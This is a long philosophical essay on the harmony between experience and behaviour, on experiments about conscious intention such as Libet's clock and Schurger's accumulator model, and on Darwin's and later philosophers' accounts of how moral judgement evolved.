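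One example is a world physically identical to ours in which pain and pleasure are swapped. A cook in that world drops a hot pan, runs to the tap and says that her hand hurts, although the burn feels wonderful. At dinner she takes a second slice of cake, although every mouthful is agony. No brain scan or other experiment could distinguish her from her counterpart in our world. Physicalists hold that such a world is impossible, but most accept that it is conceivable.

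### From counting pairings to a probability

The harmony between experience and behaviour can look like extraordinary luck. Suppose an animal has four experiences (pain, pleasure, seeing something round and seeing something triangular) and four functional states, which make it avoid things, seek them, shape its grip to a round object and shape its grip to a triangular one. If each experience goes with a different state, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible pairings. Only one matches every experience with the fitting state, and nine match none. With ten experiences and ten states, there would be 3,628,800 pairings.

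We can conclude from these numbers that harmony had a 1 in 24 chance only if we assume that all the pairings were equally likely. The usual justification for this assumption is the principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them.

Philosophers dispute this principle because its answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. If several functional states could share an experience, there would be 4⁴ = 256 pairings, and the chance of harmony would be 1 in 256. If one only distinguished harmonious laws from disharmonious ones, the chance would be 1 in 2.

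Bas van Fraassen gave an example of the same problem. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to two centimetres. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is no longer than one centimetre is 1/2. But those cubes have volumes of up to one cubic centimetre, and the largest possible volume is eight, so if all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

Cutter and Crummett give simpler laws a higher probability, rather than simply counting the possible pairings of physical states with experiences. They point out that a very simple law could give every physical state the same experience, such as a buzzing noise. They see no reason to think harmonious laws are much more likely than equally simple disharmonious ones.

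This method is better, but it may make harmony much less surprising. Suppose that, under a single law, a state feels worse the more strongly it makes an animal avoid something. That law would match every pain and pleasure to the right behaviour. An equally simple law would make states feel better the more strongly they caused avoidance. If these were the only candidates, the chance of the right match would be 1/2, however many pains and pleasures there were.

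Other candidates include laws that have nothing to do with avoidance, but there is no agreed list. Mørch is more cautious than Cutter and Crummett, claiming only that a mismatch would have had a probability above 0.5, perhaps far above.

### Why causal power is not enough

An interactionist who says that pain goes with avoidance because it causes avoidance must still explain why it doesn't cause approach. James took it for granted that an animal would seek what pleased it. If pain instead made animals approach things and pleasure made them retreat, natural selection would favour animals that found food painful, because they would eat it. Useful things would then hurt, even though feelings still had effects and natural selection worked as usual.

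William Robinson made this kind of objection in 2007 and Joseph Corabi in 2014. It shows that James's pattern does not favour interactionism in general over epiphenomenalism in general. An interactionist can predict the pattern by adding that pain causes avoidance in particular, but an epiphenomenalist can equally predict it by adding that pain accompanies avoidance.

Physicalists who identify pain with a functional state seem to have a better answer. If pain is the state that makes animals avoid things, an animal could not have one without the other. Cutter and Crummett accept that this identity would explain the harmony between pain and avoidance. But they think functionalism in general is only the view that pain is some functional state or other. Unless we can work out which one by reasoning alone, functionalism gives us no more reason than dualism does to expect pain to be the avoidance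 state.

Cutter and Crummett are right that a necessary truth can be hard to predict. The trillionth decimal digit of pi could not have been different, but someone who has not looked it up can reasonably assign a probability of 1/10 to its being 7. Whether harmony counts against functionalism then depends on whether some other plausible theory predicts it better.

### Necessary links between feeling and action

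Some functionalists think that "pain" just means a state with the right causes and effects. They can say that the cook in the swapped world would still be in pain, so there would be no luck to explain. Montesinos, Lawal and colleagues argue in *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* that people who use the argument as evidence for God often take this view too lightly. But anyone who can coherently imagine the swapped world has a reason to reject this kind of functionalism.

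Mørch proposes a different necessary link. On the "phenomenal powers" view, feelings produce their effects because of how they feel. Mørch imagines Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and has never learned how people react to it. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience, without watching how other people react, that pain will make anyone who feels it try to avoid it, unless they have some other motive.

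The view has an advantage over a list of laws because its one general principle does not mention avoidance. The link between pain and avoidance follows from that principle and what pain is like. Given that link, natural selection can explain why burns and hunger hurt, as James wanted.

People sometimes seek pain. In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch answers that masochists seem to want the pleasure or excitement that comes with certain pains, and that someone who cleans a wound accepts pain now to prevent worse pain later. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia are harder to explain, since they say they feel pain but do not mind it. Mørch suggests that ordinary pain has two felt parts, a sensation and an unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the sensation.

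Maya's prediction is plausible, but it concerns what people try to do, not how their bodies move. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is hard to conceive of pain making someone try to get more of it, but they find it easy to conceive of pain putting out a candle on the other side of the world, or pushing particles in the brain in ways that do not help the person avoid pain.

Natural selection could close part of this gap. If trying to withdraw always had some distinctive effect in the brain, animals in which that effect activated the right muscles would do better than others. But the phenomenal powers view does not guarantee that different attempts have different effects in the brain.

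The view is also less convincing for perception, because seeing blue does not obviously motivate any action. Mørch acknowledges that it is less clear how the view would apply to colours. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* argues that James's argument succeeds only if the self has causal powers too. *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* (2024) concludes that Mørch's view does not explain why sensations seem adaptive.

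Mørch thinks the view fits best with Russellian monism, which would reconcile it with causal closure but brings back the combination problem.

### Whether pain is bad only because of its role

Another response denies that the swapped world would be a disaster. Perhaps pain is bad only because people dislike and avoid it. If so, the feeling we call pleasure would be bad for people who disliked and avoided it, and the bad feelings would always be the ones people avoid.

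Cutter and Crummett ask what "dislike" means here. If it means a felt dislike, the same puzzle arises again, since the laws might have paired felt dislike with seeking. If it means only a tendency to behave in certain ways, they think the view gets obvious cases wrong. They imagine a disembodied mind with exactly the experiences of someone under torture. It cannot run away or cry out, but its experience still seems terrible.

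This example is a persuasive objection to the claim that badness depends wholly on outward behaviour. Pain asymbolia is less helpful because patients lose both the unpleasantness of pain and the wish to escape it, so their condition does not show whether one could remain without the other.

A more radical response is that nothing is really good or bad, and that no experience gives anyone a reason to do anything. Cutter and Crummett reply that the claim that excruciating pain is bad is about as self-evident as anything in philosophy. Montesinos and colleagues answer that someone who denies objective values can still call pain bad in the sense that people dislike it. That is a fair defence, but there would still be semantic harmony even if nothing were objectively good or bad. People would still be right about which of their experiences resemble one another, and their reports of severe pain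 would still accompany more intense pains than their reports of mild pain.

### Designers and laws that favour good outcomes

Cutter and Crummett think a God would have good reason to make experience fit behaviour, because otherwise no one could act sensibly on what they felt or saw. They therefore count this fit as evidence for God.

How strongly this evidence supports the existence of a God depends heavily on how unlikely harmony would be without one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.05 probability that a God chooses the psychophysical laws, and that such a God would have an even chance of choosing harmonious ones. If the chance of harmony without such a God is 1 in 24, as in the toy example, finding that experience fits behaviour should raise the probability of such a God from 0.05 to about 0.39. If that chance is 1 in 2, the probability should stay at 0.05.

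Adam Pautz regards normative harmony as a deeply troubling problem for dualists, but he objects that one might as well infer from the amount of cheese in the world that there is a God whose main aim was to create it. Cutter and Crummett reply that a God who cared only about cheese would be an arbitrary invention. They argue that an all-knowing God would know what was valuable and so have a reason to produce it.

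Another objection is that the universe does not look like the work of someone who wanted harmony. Saad (2022) points out in *Harmony in a panpsychist world* that if only living things are conscious, hardly any of the universe's matter takes part in harmonious experience. Montesinos and colleagues add that the world contains significant disharmony, which they think better fits a universe that merely tends towards the good. A possible example is an addict who craves a drug that no longer gives any pleasure. Neither point rules out a God with other aims, but both make it harder to say that harmony is what we would expect from God.

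A basic law of nature might favour harmony without a designer. In 2019 Saad suggested a law under which an experience causes whatever physical response is most appropriate to it, within certain limits. Such a law would break causal closure if the brain would otherwise have done something else. Cutter and Crummett describe a version that respects closure, in which each physical state produces the experience that best suits its role. Either law would explain the fit, but Saad himself asks why the universe should have such a law when so many others were possible.

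### Many minds and many worlds

Saad's later paper uses panpsychism to make the harmony between experience and behaviour less striking. A person's lottery win is less puzzling if thousands of other people bought tickets and lost. Similarly, if rocks, stars or particles have experiences that mostly do not fit what they do, it is less puzzling that experience and behaviour match in a few cases, such as human beings.

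People who think that only living things are conscious cannot easily give the same answer. They would have to suppose that most people who wince and cry out are not in pain, which would undermine our reasons for thinking we know what other people feel.

The toy example shows both the attraction of Saad's idea and its main difficulty. If 100 kinds of conscious thing each had one of the 24 pairings at random, the chance that at least one kind got everything right would be 1 − (23/24)¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. But the chance that human beings did would still be 1 in 24, just as Winslow's own chance of winning does not depend on how many other people bought tickets.

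Saad replies that Winslow knows how lotteries work, whereas we have no comparable knowledge of how we came to be among the harmonious minds. This is true, but it gives us little reason to think our own chances improve when there are more minds. Saad's answer also works only if most non-living minds are disharmonious, which panpsychism alone does not imply.

Physicists sometimes explain why the universe permits life by supposing that many universes exist and that observers can exist only in those suited to life. Cutter and Crummett argue that this reasoning does not apply to harmony. The people in the swapped world would be conscious observers too, so even if every possible set of psychophysical laws held somewhere, it would still be surprising to find ourselves in such a harmonious universe.

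Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, answers that not every conscious creature could discuss why experience fits behaviour. People can take science or philosophy seriously only if their experiences seem to them fairly complete and mostly accurate. He argues that experiences could seem that way only to creatures whose psychophysical laws appeared harmonious. So if all possible worlds exist, or a great many do, it is unsurprising that anyone who thinks about the problem finds apparent harmony.

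This is plausible for perception, since a physicist who saw only static could hardly trust her instruments. It is less plausible for pleasure and pain, because a physicist who found eating painful could apparently still read a thermometer. Gómez-Torrente's answer also requires other possible worlds to be as real as this one. He thinks harmony somewhat supports this idea, but many people will find it harder to believe than a lucky set of laws.

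### Why psychophysical laws apply to anything

All these responses assume that the universe contains some experiences and ask why they fit behaviour. Cutter and Saad (2024), in *The problem of nomological harmony*, ask a more basic question about laws of nature of every kind, which is why they apply to the state the universe started in. A universe might have started in a state to which none of its laws applied. For example, its only law might have described how charged particles move, while every particle in it was neutral, and then nothing further would have happened.

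In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony* (2026), Schmid asks the same question about consciousness: why do the psychophysical laws match the states of the universe so that any experiences occur at all? Suppose the only such law had linked pain to an arrangement of atoms that never occurred. Human bodies could have evolved as they did, but the cook would have been a zombie, with no pain to match or mismatch her behaviour.

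The candidate answers are much the same as before. Cutter and Saad consider a designer, higher laws that favour good outcomes, many universes, and properties with essential causal powers. They also consider the view, named after David Hume, that laws only summarise what happens. On this view, there could be no law about pain without pains to summarise, but a summary of when pains occur does not explain why there are any.

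Schmid finds that several of these answers face new difficulties when applied to experience. Observer selection, though, seems to work better here than for the swapped world. People in the swapped world could wonder about their laws, but in a world without experience nobody would be conscious of anything, including the lack of harmony. As before, observer selection helps only if there are many universes with different laws.

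Functionalists who think that the physical facts entail experience a priori do not need separate laws to match the universe's states. For them, Schmid's question becomes why the universe contains brains or anything else with the right organisation.

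## Experiments on conscious intention and action

Most arguments about whether pains and decisions have effects assume that a decision comes before the movement it seems to cause. If the brain has already begun a movement by the time a person decides to make it, the decision cannot have started it. The physiologist Benjamin Libet tested the assumption in the early 1980s.

### Libet's clock

In the second or so before people move of their own accord, the voltage at the top of the scalp gradually becomes more negative. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered this "readiness potential" in 1965. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared when the potential began with when people felt an urge to move.

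Participants watched a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. Libet asked them to let the urge come by itself, without planning. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. Six students took part, and five provided enough usable data.

The readiness potential is hard to see in a single trial, so Libet averaged 40 movements at a time. Participants felt the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. When all 40 movements had felt spontaneous, the potential typically began 535 milliseconds before the muscle activity and 343 milliseconds before the urge. Libet concluded that the brain begins voluntary acts unconsciously, though he thought people could still consciously stop a movement at the last moment.

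Libet also tested how accurately people used the clock by giving them faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. On average they placed the pulses only 47 milliseconds too early. But urges may be harder to time than pulses. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep up to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button, and the later the beep came, the later people thought they had decided. People therefore seem to infer when they decided partly from what happens afterwards. Errors of this size are still too small to close Libet's gap.

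It is also unclear when the potential begins. Libet's team judged this partly by eye, and *Lost in time* (2015) describes a replication in which one method of determining the start placed the urge before the potential for one participant. Averaging across trials can also mislead. If brain activity began a second before movement in 10 trials out of 40, and 200 milliseconds before in the rest, the average would start to rise a second before movement.

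*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) found a broadly similar order of events across later studies. But only six studies had measured the time between the start of brain activity and the urge to move, and the combined estimate was very uncertain.

### Random fluctuations

Libet assumed that the potential begins when the brain decides to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, suggest that it may begin before the brain has decided anything. In their model, activity in the brain's motor areas rises and falls at random. Someone who has agreed to move at some point is already close to moving, and does so when the activity happens to cross a threshold. In each small step of time Δt, the activity x changes by

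Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

where I is a steady push towards moving, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a random number that averages zero, and c sets the size of the fluctuations. Schurger's team used I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without fluctuations, x would level off at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22 and the person would never move. With them, x typically strays about 0.1 to either side of 0.22, so sooner or later it crosses the threshold.

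The smooth build-up comes from looking only at the moments before a movement. If someone charts a lake's level in the week before each flood, the average level will rise through the week even if the rain is random, because floods happen only when the lake is high and its level changes little from day to day. The chart leaves out the many similar rises that don't end in a flood.

Schurger's team chose the model's settings to match how long their 16 participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the readiness potential of the 14 participants who had a clear one. In a second experiment, people had to press a button as soon as they heard a click, which came at a random moment. According to the model, people should respond fastest when their brain activity is already near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage before the click was more negative when people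 responded quickly, although they could not have known that a click was coming.

On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is also when participants reported the urge, so the urge would not come too late to influence the movement. Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the potential reflects random fluctuations, and they leave open whether the urge helps cause the movement.

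Other explanations remain possible. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) argues that the evidence for the model is only indirect, because activity that climbed steadily, at a different speed in each trial, could produce much the same results. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) found that brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before people chose to act than before they acted on instruction. This suggests some regular preparation, though the model can reproduce the result if the fluctuations shrink before a movement. *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome* (Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 people pressing buttons and linked the potential to the effect they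 expected from a press, which random fluctuations alone would not explain.

The early part of the potential does not seem to be a conscious intention either. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. Sometimes a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold still and report whether they had been preparing to press. They said yes after 27 per cent of the tones, said no after 40 per cent, could not stop in time after 24 per cent, and were unsure after the rest. The readiness potential was visible in 20 of the students, and in them it was no stronger before a "yes" than before a "no".

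Some earlier experiments found a stronger potential when people said they were preparing. Gavenas and colleagues found the same pattern in their data when they included trials in which people could not stop among the "yes" trials. The earlier experiments may therefore have included movements that were already under way.

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, recorded activity much closer in time to the felt intention. In a paralysed person whose brain implant triggered real hand movements by stimulating the muscles, nerve cells in the motor cortex became active at about the time the person felt the intention to move. This fits a late commitment to moving, but the evidence comes from a single person.

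### Choices with consequences

Libet's participants chose when to move, and the timing had no consequences. A cook makes a similarly arbitrary choice when she takes one of two identical eggs from a box. But she has reasons to weigh when she decides whether to serve fish that smells slightly off.

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of choice. They analysed data from 18 of the 20 people they recruited. Participants rated 50 non-profit organisations, including groups on opposite sides of debates about guns and abortion. They then saw the organisations' causes in pairs and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks, the key determined which organisation might receive $1,000. In others, each organisation might receive $500 whichever key they pressed. After the experiment, a lottery selected which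 donations the researchers would actually make.

People took an average of 2.3 seconds to make the consequential choices, and 91 per cent of the time they picked the organisation they had rated higher. They made the arbitrary choices in about a second, and their ratings made almost no difference. A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but little or none preceded the consequential ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared each person's faster consequential choices with their slower arbitrary ones, so the longer thinking time probably does not explain it.

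The evidence that the potential was completely absent is weaker, since one statistical analysis was inconclusive. But even a much smaller potential is a problem for the view that it marks the unconscious decision behind every voluntary act. People pressed the same keys in both conditions, and a later signal from the motor cortex did not differ between the conditions.

These results do not show that conscious thought produced the consequential choices. Maoz and colleagues did not ask when people became aware of deciding, partly because watching a clock can change the readiness potential. They also expect some other brain activity to lead up to such choices.

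### Stimulating the brain

Patients sometimes stay awake during brain surgery, so they can describe what they feel when a surgeon stimulates a particular spot. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) reports on seven such patients. Stimulating the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity.

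Desmurget and colleagues reported the opposite result when they stimulated the premotor cortex, which is further forward. The stimulation moved patients' mouths and limbs, but the patients firmly denied having moved.

A person can therefore intend to move without moving, or move without being aware of it. These findings don't show that intentions normally have no effect on movement. Matches start fires, even though a damp match may fail to light and lightning can start a fire without one. The current in the premotor cortex may have bypassed the stage at which an intention normally contributes.

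There were few patients, and their illnesses may have affected the results. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* points out that one patient's tumour, near the stimulated part of the parietal cortex, might have reorganised the area. The parietal cortex is also not the only region involved, since the British Psychological Society notes that stimulating the supplementary motor cortex, at the front of the brain, can produce an urge to move.

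National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* presents the findings as a challenge to Descartes' dualism. But Descartes thought that bodies affect minds, so he could have expected an electric current in the brain to change what a patient wanted, and an epiphenomenalist would expect this too.

In *How Thoughts Give Rise to Action*, Zschorlich and Köhling (2013) found more direct signs that intentions shape movement. They asked people to hold in mind an intention to move the wrist in a certain direction, then stimulated the motor cortex with a magnetic pulse barely strong enough to cause a twitch. The pulse set the timing of the movement, but the intention determined its direction and force. Without an intention, the muscles contracted weakly and in no particular direction.

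### Plans and later behaviour

An intention can also matter because someone forms it well in advance. Before any readiness potential began, Libet's participants had consciously agreed to flex their hands. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it, but this alone does not show that the intention causes the behaviour. Someone who exercises every day out of habit will also say that she intends to exercise tomorrow. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 47 experiments in which a treatment strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. The intentions apparently had some effect, though the treatments might also have changed behaviour in other ways.

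Psychologists have studied "implementation intentions" in particular detail. These are plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", for example "if I finish lunch, I will eat an apple". A goal such as "I want to eat more fruit", by contrast, leaves open when and how to act.

In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a trial at a company that offered its employees free flu vaccinations. Everyone in the trial received a letter with the times and places of the clinics. Some letters, chosen at random, also included a prompt to write down a planned date for the vaccination, or a planned date and time. Among employees who received the ordinary letter, 33.1 per cent got vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those prompted for a date and time. It was 1.5 points higher among those prompted only for a date, an increase that could have been due to chance.

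The average effect across many trials is larger. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. If success follows a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of those without one. Researchers have since compared 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people rehearsed them and were strongly motivated.

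The effect seems to be smaller in children. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 42 studies of 12,957 children with an average age of about 11. They found an effect of 0.31 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.41). On the same assumption as before, the average child with a plan did better than about 62 per cent of those without one.

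Random assignment makes it unlikely that the planners were more conscientious to begin with. But a request to write a plan also draws attention to the goal and may work partly as a reminder. In the vaccination trial, both groups received a reminder, so the extra effect came from the request to plan, although some employees may have ignored that request.

Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that when someone makes an if-then plan, the situation named in the plan comes to trigger the action. Someone who has planned to eat an apple after lunch may reach for one without deciding again. An action can therefore depend on conscious planning even if no conscious decision comes immediately before it. Even if Libet was right about the last half-second before a movement, conscious planning hours earlier could still have influenced it.

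### Separating a feeling from its brain state

As with the headache and the aspirin, nobody can change the experience of intending without changing the brain. Making a plan changes the brain, as does an electric current, and a drug that removed the feeling of intending would also alter nerve cell activity.

Suppose a future trial found that people followed a plan only if they had formed it consciously. Identity theorists and epiphenomenalists could both accept the result. On either view, conscious planning involves a different brain state from unconscious planning, and this difference changes what people do. None of these experiments looked for the departures from ordinary physics and chemistry that interactionists expect in nerve cells.

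Scientists who ask whether conscious intentions make a difference often count the brain states involved as part of the intention. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, for instance, allows that conscious intentions may be reducible to physical states. Trials can show whether intentions in this sense matter, and timing experiments may help to show when. But neither can test the feeling of intending separately from the brain states. If the employees at Milkman's company had been zombies, physically identical but without consciousness, the company would by definition have recorded the same rise of 4.2 percentage points.

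## From social instinct to moral judgement

A person can form a plan and carry it out without thinking that she ought to. The employees who wrote down a date for their flu vaccination, for example, may just have wanted to stay well. Moral awareness requires more than the ability to plan and act, and in *The Descent of Man* (1871) Charles Darwin tried to explain where it comes from. He agreed with earlier writers that the moral sense is by far the most important difference between humans and other animals, but he thought it grew out of abilities that many animals share.

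Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and their young, "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Despite the word "inevitably", he presented this as a highly probable prediction about how memory, sympathy and language would change a social animal, not as a logical necessity.

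### Darwin's four stages

The process starts with instincts that make animals enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy and help one another. Darwin repeated a report of an old, blind pelican in Utah that was so fat that its companions must have been feeding it for a long time. He did not think such sympathy extended to a whole species, or that every social animal had much of it, since some herds gore their wounded members to death.

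The next step in Darwin's account is memory. According to Darwin, social feelings are always present, whereas hunger and anger are strong for a while, then fade and are hard to recall vividly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man's hunger has a strength of 8 and his concern for his friend a strength of 5, so he takes his friend's bread. After he has eaten, his hunger drops to 1 but his concern is still 5. An animal with little memory would think no more about it, but the man cannot help going back over what he did, and his hunger now seems a weaker motive than the concern he acted against. He feels dissatisfied and resolves to act differently, which Darwin calls conscience.

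Swallows and house martins often fly south in autumn and leave their last chicks to die. One naturalist examined 36 nests late in the season and found dead chicks in 12 and abandoned eggs in 8 more. Darwin thought that if a mother bird had a human memory, she would feel agonies of remorse at the end of her journey, when the urge to migrate had gone and she could not stop picturing her young.

Once animals have language, the community can express its wishes about how each member should behave, and sympathy makes the members care about those wishes. Darwin cites a report by a magistrate in Western Australia about an Aboriginal man on his farm who thought he had a duty to kill a woman from a distant tribe because one of his wives had died of disease. The magistrate threatened him with life in prison. He stayed for some months, but grew very thin and said he could not rest or eat. He then disappeared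 for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife said he had killed someone.

In the last step, people who regularly follow their social feelings come to do so by habit, without a struggle, so that a hungry man no longer thinks of stealing.

None of this determines what an animal will think is right. If people lived exactly as hive-bees do, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. Frances Power Cobbe feared that human virtue would not survive if people accepted his theory. Such a loss would be a reason to worry about the theory, but not evidence against it.

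Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder solution than killing its brothers. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had practised infanticide. But he also thought that social instincts alone would probably never have led anyone to love an enemy without reason and teaching. If reasoning can change people's morality that much, intelligent bees might also come to question the killing.

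### Regret and the judgement that one ought

Darwin explains why an animal might wish it had acted differently, but he may not explain why it would judge that it ought to have.

Suppose a cook has wanted her own restaurant for years. A friend begs her for money, and in a burst of pity she hands over her savings. The pity soon passes, but she still wants the restaurant and regrets the gift every day. As in Darwin's account of remorse, a brief feeling overrode a lasting one. Yet she need not think she did anything wrong, and may even be sure she did the right thing.

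Darwin could answer that ambition is not a social instinct, and that only social instincts produce a conscience. But then a feeling's persistence is not enough to turn regret into a moral judgement, and he would have to say what else is needed.

Darwin could also appeal to public opinion. He says the word "ought" seems to imply only that someone is conscious of a rule of conduct, wherever it came from, and that we even say a pointer ought to point. But people can be conscious of a rule without accepting it. A new waiter may know that the kitchen staff never tell customers about spoiled fish, and feel miserable at the thought that they will despise him for telling, yet still judge that he ought to speak up. Darwin defines a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. The waiter fits this definition, but his disapproval is what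 the four stages were supposed to explain.

This problem is different from David Hume's point that no fact about how things are entails that anyone ought to do anything. *Darwinian Morality* (Wilson, 2009) lists Hume's argument among the reasons many philosophers distrust biological approaches to ethics. The argument counts against deriving moral conclusions from biology, but Darwin was mostly trying to explain why people draw moral conclusions at all. He did go further when he suggested taking the general good of the community as the standard of morality.

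Swinburne once endorsed Darwin's proposition but withdrew his support in the 2004 edition of his book. He now argues that a creature with moral awareness must be able to contrast what it desires with what is desirable, or good overall, and must count the good of other creatures as part of what is desirable. A clever social animal might never do this, and might call an action good only because it felt like doing it or expected to enjoy it. Swinburne gives the example of a tiger that wants to help another tiger in distress, and in that sense thinks it good to help, but does not believe that helping other tigers matters when it has no wish to help them.

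Swinburne thinks that once a creature understood the difference, it could reason its way to further moral judgements, for example by seeing that helping a stranger is much like helping a neighbour. Natural selection might also favour such a creature, because a parent who had lost much of her affection for a child would still look after it out of duty. But he thinks that understanding the difference in the first place requires a new concept, which may have needed a genetic mutation, and he sees no particular reason to expect this unless there is a God.

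Swinburne's distinction shows what Darwin left out, but the suggestion about a mutation is doubtful. People presumably did not need a special mutation to acquire the concept of a prime number or a mortgage. An animal with a good memory could begin to distinguish the desired from the desirable in its own life, for example when it wanted more fermented fruit but remembered feeling ill the last time. It would still have to learn to take the good of others into account, but Swinburne gives no reason to think that intelligence and sympathy could not lead it to do so.

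### Altruism without morality, and morality without altruism

Swinburne quotes Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's remark in *Unto Others* (1998) that someone can be an altruist without being moved by moral principles, and that "the converse is also possible". A father who gets up at night to comfort his baby may act out of love, without thinking of duty. A woman who detests her dying mother may visit her only because she thinks a daughter should.

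Biologists also use "altruism" for behaviour that helps others to reproduce but reduces the animal's own reproduction, whatever the animal feels. A worker honeybee, for example, dies when she stings a mammal, because her barbed sting tears out of her body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how such behaviour can evolve among close relatives. A male bee has only one set of genes and passes all of it to each daughter. Two sisters with the same father therefore share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from their mother. That makes three quarters of their genes overall (½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾), whereas a female shares only half of her genes with her own daughter. A gene that makes workers help their mother raise more sisters can therefore spread even if the workers never breed.

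A honeybee queen usually mates with several males, so many sisters have a relatedness of less than ¾, and biologists still argue about how much of the bees' altruism kinship explains. But the calculation of kinship would be the same whether or not bees felt anything, so this kind of altruism is no evidence of a moral sense.

Natural selection could also have produced real concern for others. When early humans seldom met outsiders, those who cared about everyone around them would mostly have helped relatives and people likely to return the favour. The encyclopedia suggests that people who send money to children far away may be acting on the same tendency. They might instead be acting on a moral judgement, or on both.

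In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce distinguishes an inhibition from a prohibition to explain what moral judgement adds to social instinct. People who were overwhelmingly reluctant to kill one another could live in peace without thinking that killing was wrong. If one of them did kill, the others might be terrified of him but would not think he deserved punishment. Adams (2007), in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, writes that Joyce thinks moral judgements have "practical clout", meaning that people treat them as inescapable and authoritative whatever their own aims are. The advice "don't steal if you want to stay out of prison" is no use to a thief who doesn't mind prison, but the judgement that stealing is wrong is supposed to apply to him anyway.

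Joyce also thinks that guilt requires language. If he is right, Darwin's third stage did more than spread opinions that animals already had. *Metapsychology*'s review of Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* contrasts his view with Temple Grandin's view that people without language, such as a man called Ildefonso, have morality although they lack concepts like "just". Ildefonso is a counterexample only if he judged some acts to be wrong and was not simply kind, which is very hard to find out from someone who has no language.

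In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Christine Korsgaard (2010) identifies the missing element as "normative self-government". A creature has this capacity if its judgement that it ought to act in some way can itself move it to act. She credits Darwin with trying to explain this capacity, which she thinks more recent biologists have neglected, but finds his explanation unsatisfactory.

On her view, as Kohler (2021) explains it, an animal can learn from experience and choose between hiding places, but it cannot control what makes a hiding place worth choosing. A person who notices that she is afraid can ask whether her fear is a good reason to hide. Similarly, a cook who wants to silence her son because his crying irritates her can ask whether her irritation justifies silencing him.

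This kind of reflection seems necessary for many moral judgements, but it is not obviously sufficient. A burglar can reflect on whether money is worth the risk of prison and decide that it is. Korsgaard also argues that anyone who values her own aims must value the capacity to choose aims, in other people as well as herself. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* discusses objections to this kind of argument from Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton.

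Korsgaard suggests that moral motivation may have begun when our ancestors turned the instincts of dominance on themselves. An animal that once held back because a stronger one was watching would have come to restrain itself. This might explain why conscience can feel like an order. But an animal that leaves food for a stronger rival may only fear being bitten, without thinking that the rival is entitled to the food. Korsgaard would still have to explain how an inner command came to seem justified.

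### Gewirth's argument from agency

Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that no separate step is needed, because anyone who acts for a purpose is already committed to a moral principle. He asks each agent to reason as follows:

1. I am doing something to achieve a purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I could not pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
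4. I must therefore claim a right to freedom and well-being, which means that other people ought not to take them away. (This is the disputed move.)
5. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. I must therefore accept that every agent with purposes has the same right, or I contradict myself.

Gewirth defends the fourth step by arguing that an agent who rejected it would be accepting that other people may take away her freedom, although she has just said that she must have it.

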